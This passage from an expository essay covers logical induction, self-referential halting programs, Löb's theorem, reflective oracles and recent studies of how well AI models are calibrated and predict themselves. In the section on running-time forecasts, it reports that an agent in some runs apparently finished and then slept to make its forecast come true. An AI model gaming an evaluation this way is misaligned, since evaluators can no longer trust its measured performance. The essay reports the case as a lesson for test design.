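Garrabrant and colleagues reject the fix of checking conditional credences instead, such as the credence that a program halts given what the earlier ones did. We usually need the unconditional credence, and recovering it for the nth claim would mean summing over the 2^(n − 1) possible combinations of earlier outcomes, which would add up exponentially many small errors.

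### What prompt feedback buys

Two theorems describe how well a logical inductor does on such sequences. Both concern an efficiently generated sequence of claims φ_1, φ_2, …, each of which the theory can prove or refute. Let T_i be 1 if φ_i is provable and 0 otherwise, and let P_i(φ_i) be the inductor's credence in φ_i on day i. A tester gives each claim a weight w_i between 0 and 1, using a fast program that can take the inductor's credences into account, as long as the weights change continuously with them. The weights must add up to infinity. The average bias over the first n claims is

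B_n = sum of w_i × (P_i(φ_i) − T_i) / sum of w_i.

The theorem on recurring unbiasedness states that B_n comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if B_n converges, it converges to 0. On the clusters, the inductor's credences approach 0.5, and B_n keeps crossing 0 without converging.

This is stronger than a guarantee of calibration, which a forecaster can fake, because the tester can choose the weights. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 to 100 claims and only 60 of them are true. If the forecaster also gives 0.8 to 100 claims it knows to be true, 160 of the 200 are true, which is exactly 80 percent. A tester whose program can tell the two groups apart can put all the weight on the first group and find a bias of 0.2.

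The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback applies, and B_n converges to 0, if the tester puts weight only on claims that are spaced far enough apart. The gap must leave time to compute the answer to each claim before the inductor has to forecast the next. For the clusters, a tester could score one program, wait until its digit is known, and then score a program from a later cluster.

With prompt feedback, a good reasoner's average error eventually stays close to zero. Without it, the error keeps returning to zero but can be large in between. Neither theorem specifies how long this takes. Questions about halting within a short time provide such feedback, but whether a program ever halts may take a very long run or a difficult proof to settle. If a program runs forever and the theory can't prove it, neither theorem covers the claim that it halts.

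### Measured calibration

None of the calibration studies below, all from 2026, asked people or models how likely a program is to halt. Sultan and colleagues come closest, having generated 20 answers from each model on whether a given program terminates. The share of "terminates" answers for each program could serve as a credence in a reliability table.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a model's forecasts about its own proofs. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of proving or disproving, and gave a probability for each. It then worked on them until September 1. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated.

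| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87 problems, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 0.5 for every problem. Its probabilities were still useful for ranking, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 percent of the time.

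This study has no open cases, because a problem the model hadn't solved by the end counted as a failure. It does have clusters, since one argument solved two of the nine problems and another solved three, so there were only about six independent successes. Khaitan and colleagues also don't report how much effort went into each problem. But the gap between 54 and nine is too large for either issue to explain.

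Such overconfidence would distort the update after a failed proof attempt. Suppose our credence that a program halts is 0.5, and a model like this one fails to prove that it runs forever. If we believed the model's average forecast of a 62 percent chance of success, we would raise our credence to 0.72. With a success rate of 10 percent, we should raise it only to 0.53.

Models are also overconfident on less specialized questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, including logic puzzles but no mathematics or programs. The models' average confidence was 88 percent, but they were right 79 percent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on some easy ones, a pattern psychologists have also found in people. In the hardest version of one task, guessing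 a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34 percent, while the actual probability of being right was under 10 percent. Programs that are still undecided after long runs and many deciders are hard cases, so overconfidence seems the more likely error there too.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found better results on easier mathematics in *ConfidenceBench*. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which were calculations. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations. Over all 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105 and had the lowest expected calibration error, 0.053. The difference in Brier scores is smaller than the models' variation between runs, and one volunteer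 can't represent people in general.

The way a tester asks the question also affects calibration. *The Confidence Game* (2026) gave models the same mathematics questions in two ways, first with a plain request for an answer and a confidence, and then as part of a strategic game. The game raised stated confidence by 0.035 and lowered accuracy by 0.061, which doubled the models' overconfidence.

A larger study of people, *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course* (2026), compared the programming tasks that 203 students said they had mastered with what they could demonstrate in an oral exam. 159 students demonstrated every task they had claimed, and the other 44 made all 208 overestimates. The students gave yes-or-no reports, so we can't build a reliability table from them, but the results suggest that an average over many people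 may be a poor guide to how far to trust any one of them.

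## Forecasting programs that contain the forecaster

Calibration tests assume that stating a forecast doesn't change the outcome. The Goldbach program meets this assumption, since it does the same thing whatever anyone believes about it. But a program can contain a copy of the forecaster and act on the forecast:

```
q = the forecaster's credence that this program halts
if q < 0.8: halt
else: loop forever
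```

We call this program C and assume that the forecaster always produces its credence in finite time. Standard programming tricks give C access to its own text.

C halts if the forecaster's credence that it will halt is below 0.8, and otherwise runs forever. The credence therefore always differs from the correct value, which is 1 if C halts and 0 if it doesn't, by at least 0.2. This is Turing's argument with a credence in place of a yes-or-no answer.

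Anyone other than the forecaster can predict C by running the forecaster and reading off q. The forecaster itself can't give a q that is exactly right, even by luck, and thinking for longer doesn't help. Antihydra is hard to predict because nobody has found a proof, but its behavior doesn't depend on our credence, so a lucky guess could be exactly right.

Scoring rules also stop rewarding honesty. The Brier score is proper when the forecast doesn't affect the chance of halting, but here it does. A forecaster can state 0.79, know that C will therefore halt, and get a penalty of only 0.044. Changing the forecast to 1, the honest answer, would make C run forever and raise the penalty to 1.

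### How a logical inductor responds

Garrabrant and colleagues analyze sentences that refer to their own probability, which we can restate as a sequence of programs. Program C_n calculates the logical inductor's credence on day n that C_n halts, and halts if that credence is below 0.8. Their theorem on paradox resistance implies that

P_n("C_n halts") → 0.8.

The same is true for any other fraction between 0 and 1 used as the threshold.

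We can see why by treating each credence as the price of a share that pays $1 if C_n halts. If the price were below 75 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on each of them. Each C_n would halt because its price was below 80 cents, so every share would pay $1. This would exploit the market, which is impossible with a logical inductor. If the price were above 85 cents infinitely often, a trader could exploit the market by selling shares that never pay. The same argument works for any margin around 80 cents, however small.

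The profits shrink near 0.8 because orders must change continuously with prices. Suppose a trader orders 1,000 × (0.8 − price) shares. At a price of 0.799999, it buys a thousandth of a share and gains about $0.0002. The market can keep the trader's total gain bounded by setting prices closer and closer to 0.8.

A trader without this restriction could buy one share at any price below 0.8 and sell one at 0.8 or above. It would gain at least 20 cents a day whatever the prices were, so no market could satisfy the criterion. One defense of the restriction is that someone who can read prices only to limited precision can't switch from buying to selling at exactly 0.8.

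The theorem doesn't determine whether the price is above or below 0.8. An observer with the exact price can check this, but a trader whose orders respond continuously to the price can't make unlimited money from the difference. The theorem on recurring unbiasedness also applies, so the share of these programs that halt comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often.

### A solution or a well-behaved failure

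If 80 percent of the programs halt and the price is always very close to 0.8, the average Brier score is

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

A forecaster who stated 0.79 every day would score much better, at 0.044. But all of the programs would then halt, so the forecaster would be miscalibrated, and a trader could gain 21 cents on every share. For programs like these, the forecasts with the best score are not the best calibrated.

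A paradox-resistant inductor is still wrong about each C_n on day n, as any forecaster would be. But its credences settle down instead of swinging between 0 and 1, and its guarantees about other programs still hold. After day n, a finite calculation can determine whether C_n halts, and the inductor's credence that it does approaches 0 or 1.

### Knowing and trusting one's own credences

The inductor also learns what its own credences are. The introspection theorem concerns an efficiently generated sequence of claims φ_n, with bounds a_n and b_n that a fast program can produce, possibly from the inductor's prices as long as they depend on those prices continuously. For any efficiently generated margins δ_n > 0 that shrink to 0, there are errors ε_n that also shrink to 0, such that:

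- If P_n(φ_n) lies between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, the inductor's credence that "P_n(φ_n) is between a_n and b_n" is above 1 − ε_n.
- If P_n(φ_n) lies outside the range from a_n − δ_n to b_n + δ_n, that credence is below ε_n.

The theorem gives no guarantee when P_n(φ_n) is within δ_n of a bound. The inductor can therefore assign high probability to its credence in C_n being near 0.8 without assigning high probability to either "above 0.8" or "below 0.8".

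Another theorem concerns future credences. Let f(n) be a later day than n, which a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n), and let E_n be the inductor's expectation on day n. Then

P_n(φ_n) − E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)] → 0.

An inductor that expects its credence in a claim to average 0.6 next week should thus already have a credence of about 0.6.

The self-trust theorem says, roughly, that if the inductor learned that its later credence in φ_n would be above p_n, its credence now would be at least p_n. The exact version uses a weight w_n, which is 0 if the later credence is at most p_n, rises in a straight line, and is 1 if the later credence is p_n + δ_n or more. It states that

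E_n[w_n × (1 if φ_n is true, 0 if not)] ≥ p_n × E_n[w_n] − (an error that tends to 0).

Here δ_n can be any efficiently generated sequence of positive fractions, and a fast program must be able to produce p_n, again possibly from the prices.

The theorem would be false with a sharp cutoff instead of a gradual weight. Suppose C_n used the credence on day f(n) instead of day n. If we learned that this later credence would be 0.8 or more, we would know that C_n runs forever, so our credence that it halts should be 0. With a gradual weight, p_n = 0.79 and δ_n = 0.005, later credences just below and just above 0.8 get full weight, and we can expect about 80 percent of such programs to halt.

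### Löb's theorem

Trusting itself is harder for a reasoner that accepts only proofs. To rely on a copy of itself without checking the copy's proofs, a verifier that uses Peano arithmetic needs to prove "if Peano arithmetic proves S, then S is true" for each claim S that the copy might prove. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that Peano arithmetic can prove this only if it proves S.

For the proof, suppose a theory T proves "if T proves S, then S". We can build a sentence L that is equivalent in T to "if T proves L, then S".

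1. If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. Combining this with L itself, T proves S.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
3. By our assumption about S, T therefore proves "if T proves L, then S". That is L, so T proves L.
4. By step 1, T proves S.

Löb's theorem settles a halting question that looks as if it could go either way. Suppose a program searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the program itself halts, and stops if it finds one. Peano arithmetic proves "if there is a proof that the program halts, then it halts", since the search would find the proof. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so the program halts. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a program that instead searches for a proof that it *never* halts will run forever, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that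 it does.

If the verifier could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1. An agent that must prove its own soundness before acting will therefore never act, unless its axioms are inconsistent. It can prove the soundness of a copy with weaker axioms, but that copy can only do the same for a copy with even weaker axioms.

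A logical inductor avoids this because it needs only high credence. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, an inductor based on it assigns the statement "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" a credence that tends to 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is unimpressive by itself, because an algorithm that assumes every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction would do the same. But the inductor also learns to assign low credence to the consistency of inconsistent theories in an efficiently generated sequence, even if their shortest proofs of a contradiction are very long.

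The non-dogmatism theorem implies that a logical inductor's credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length tends to a value below 1. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out the inductor's self-trust, because the inductor never proves that its beliefs are true. The self-trust theorem holds only on average and in the long run, so it guarantees nothing about any particular decision.

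### Oracles that can toss a coin

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by using randomness. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. The oracle in this paper answers questions of the form "is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?" M can toss coins and consult the same oracle, but it must output 0 or 1 with probability 1. The oracle is reflective if it answers yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below p. When the probability equals p, the oracle can answer at random.

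Suppose C queries an oracle on whether C's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.8, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. Let r be the probability that C outputs 1, which is also the probability that the oracle returns no. If r were above 0.8, the oracle would always have to return yes, making r equal to 0. If r were below 0.8, it would always have to return no, making r equal to 1. Only r = 0.8 is consistent, so C outputs 1 exactly 80 percent of the time and 0.8 is the correct credence. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can handle all such machines.

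This solution depends on C always producing an output. For machines that might run forever, a stronger version of the rule requires the oracle to answer yes if the probability of outputting 1 is above p, and no if the probability of outputting 0 is above 1 − p. If C loops instead of outputting 0, the second condition never applies. The oracle may then answer yes every time, so C always loops even though the answer implies that it usually outputs 1. A reflective oracle doesn't solve the halting problem, because it can treat a machine that never finishes as if it had produced an output.

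No computer can fully implement a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles can be approximated. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) compares this approximation to an algorithm that we can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. We can't tell how close the current answer is, as with the rule that gives every running program a credence of 0.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly stricter definition, under which a program can find any machine's output probabilities by repeatedly halving the range. For C, the oracle would answer yes at 0.5 and 0.75, no at 0.875, and so on toward 0.8. The program can approximate the probability to any precision, but it can't confirm that the value is exactly 0.8, so it can't use that fact to build a new paradox.

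### Why simulating oneself doesn't work

Without an oracle, an agent might try to predict its own output by running a copy of itself. If the copy starts by running another copy, and so on, none of them ever returns an answer. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the same problem for two players in Matching Pennies, a game in which each player picks heads or tails, and one wins if the picks match while the other wins if they differ. If each player's program runs the other's to predict its pick, both run forever.

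Simulation also can't be faster than the agent itself. Suppose the agent answers in T steps, including a complete step-by-step simulation of itself. The simulation takes at least T steps, and using its result takes at least one more, so T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible.

A shortcut can predict what some agents will do. For example, if an agent adds the numbers from 1 to a million one by one, a formula gives the sum immediately. But Turing's argument rules out a shortcut that works for all agents, since an agent can run the predictor on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts.

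An agent can still use a model of itself that needs less computation and is sometimes wrong. Wyeth and colleagues study an idealized agent called Self-AIXI, which chooses each action by predicting its own later actions instead of planning them all. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's real strategy was among those included in its self-model, but gave no set of strategies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a set using a reflective oracle. They find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share an oracle, but consider it sensible for an agent to use the same oracle to model itself and its environment.

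### Deciding how long to think

A self-model is useful only if it saves more than it costs. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed choosing computations the way one chooses other actions, by their expected benefit:

value of a computation = expected value of the choice made after it − expected value of the choice made now − cost.

Suppose a bet wins $10 if a program halts and loses $10 if it runs forever. With a credence of 0.4 in halting, betting loses $2 on average, so we decline. Now suppose a test comes out positive for 80 percent of halting programs and 20 percent of the others. Betting only after a positive result gains

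0.4 × 0.8 × $10 − 0.6 × 0.2 × $10 = $2

on average. If the test costs $1, its value is $1.

A weaker test that comes out positive for 60 percent of programs that halt and 40 percent of those that never halt is worth nothing before costs, because a positive result raises our credence only to 0.5, which isn't enough to make the bet profitable. But two such independent tests are worth $0.48 before costs if we bet only when both are positive. We would miss this value if we evaluated computations one at a time, as Russell and Wefald did in practice to keep the calculation simple. Cutoff rules based only on the next step have the same weakness.

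Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, and so does deciding whether to make the estimate. We can stop this regress by letting each level of deliberation use at most a tenth as many steps as the level below it. For a task of a million steps, the sixth level gets one step and the seventh gets none, and all the levels together add about 11 percent to the task's steps. The agent's designer can choose the share in advance by checking what worked well on similar tasks, so the agent doesn't have to deliberate about it.

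The cost of self-prediction varies widely in practice. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate how many tokens (words or pieces of words) they would process on coding tasks. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6 percent as much as the tasks themselves. Estimates from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the tasks, so running the tasks would be a cheaper way to find out.

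### Can language models predict when they will stop?

A language model's response is a computation that halts, usually when the model produces an end marker. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues found that the internal states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters contain information about the length of the response. They trained a simple linear predictor on these states. On ordinary text, its error was 57 to 88 percent of a statistical baseline's. When a model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was about to reconsider, the predicted length rose by more than 70 tokens on average.

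DiffusionGemma, which refines all parts of a response together instead of writing from left to right, settles on a length even earlier. In an example from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), it was asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first round, it gave a probability of nearly 1 to blank padding at every position beyond 55, and the final response had 50 tokens. The padding probability at a position is in effect a credence that the response will have ended by then.

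In both cases, researchers read the prediction from inside the model. Models do worse when asked to state a prediction. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimated their own running times by a factor of four to seven across 68 tasks, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three newer agents to forecast their running times on 222 tasks, then measured the times in separate runs:

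| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Typical error | Forecasts too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | factor of 3.8 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | factor of 2.9 | 66% |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | factor of 2.6 | 63% |

When told how long to work, GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18. But in 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then slept. An agent that can wait can make a forecast of its own running time come true, which is the reverse of what C does. A test of self-prediction therefore has to prevent the agent from adjusting its behavior to match its forecast.

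By contrast, all eight models that Bai and colleagues tested on 500 coding tasks underestimated how many tokens they would use, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39. Some of this error is unavoidable, because across four runs of the same task, the highest token count was about twice the lowest.

### Can they predict whether they will succeed?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most gave higher chances to tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't. On longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

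In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how likely an agent built on the same model was to solve each of 100 harder coding tasks. The last two columns show how often a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after seeing the solution | Ranking before the attempt | Ranking after seeing the solution |
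|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished solution didn't help the models tell successes from failures and may have made them worse at it, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Asking them to look for bugs first reduced overconfidence. But it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so a simple statistical correction worked better for that model. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the gap between predicted and actual success on one set of computer tasks was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

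Overconfidence leads to bad decisions even when a model acts sensibly on its estimates. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts that each paid $1 if the model succeeded at a task and cost $1 if it failed, with half of the tasks within the model's ability. The models' choices made sense given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost no profit.

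The evidence is mixed on whether models have any information about themselves that an outsider couldn't learn. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of their own behavior correlated at most 0.24 with what they did. When the models predicted from records of their past behavior, the correlation was 0.19, but another model given the same records reached 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict themselves and each other, and found that each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.

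The first two results are closer to a forecasting task because they compare predictions directly. They suggest treating a model's stated chance of success as one piece of evidence and correcting it with the model's record on similar tasks, a correction that another forecaster can make just as well.
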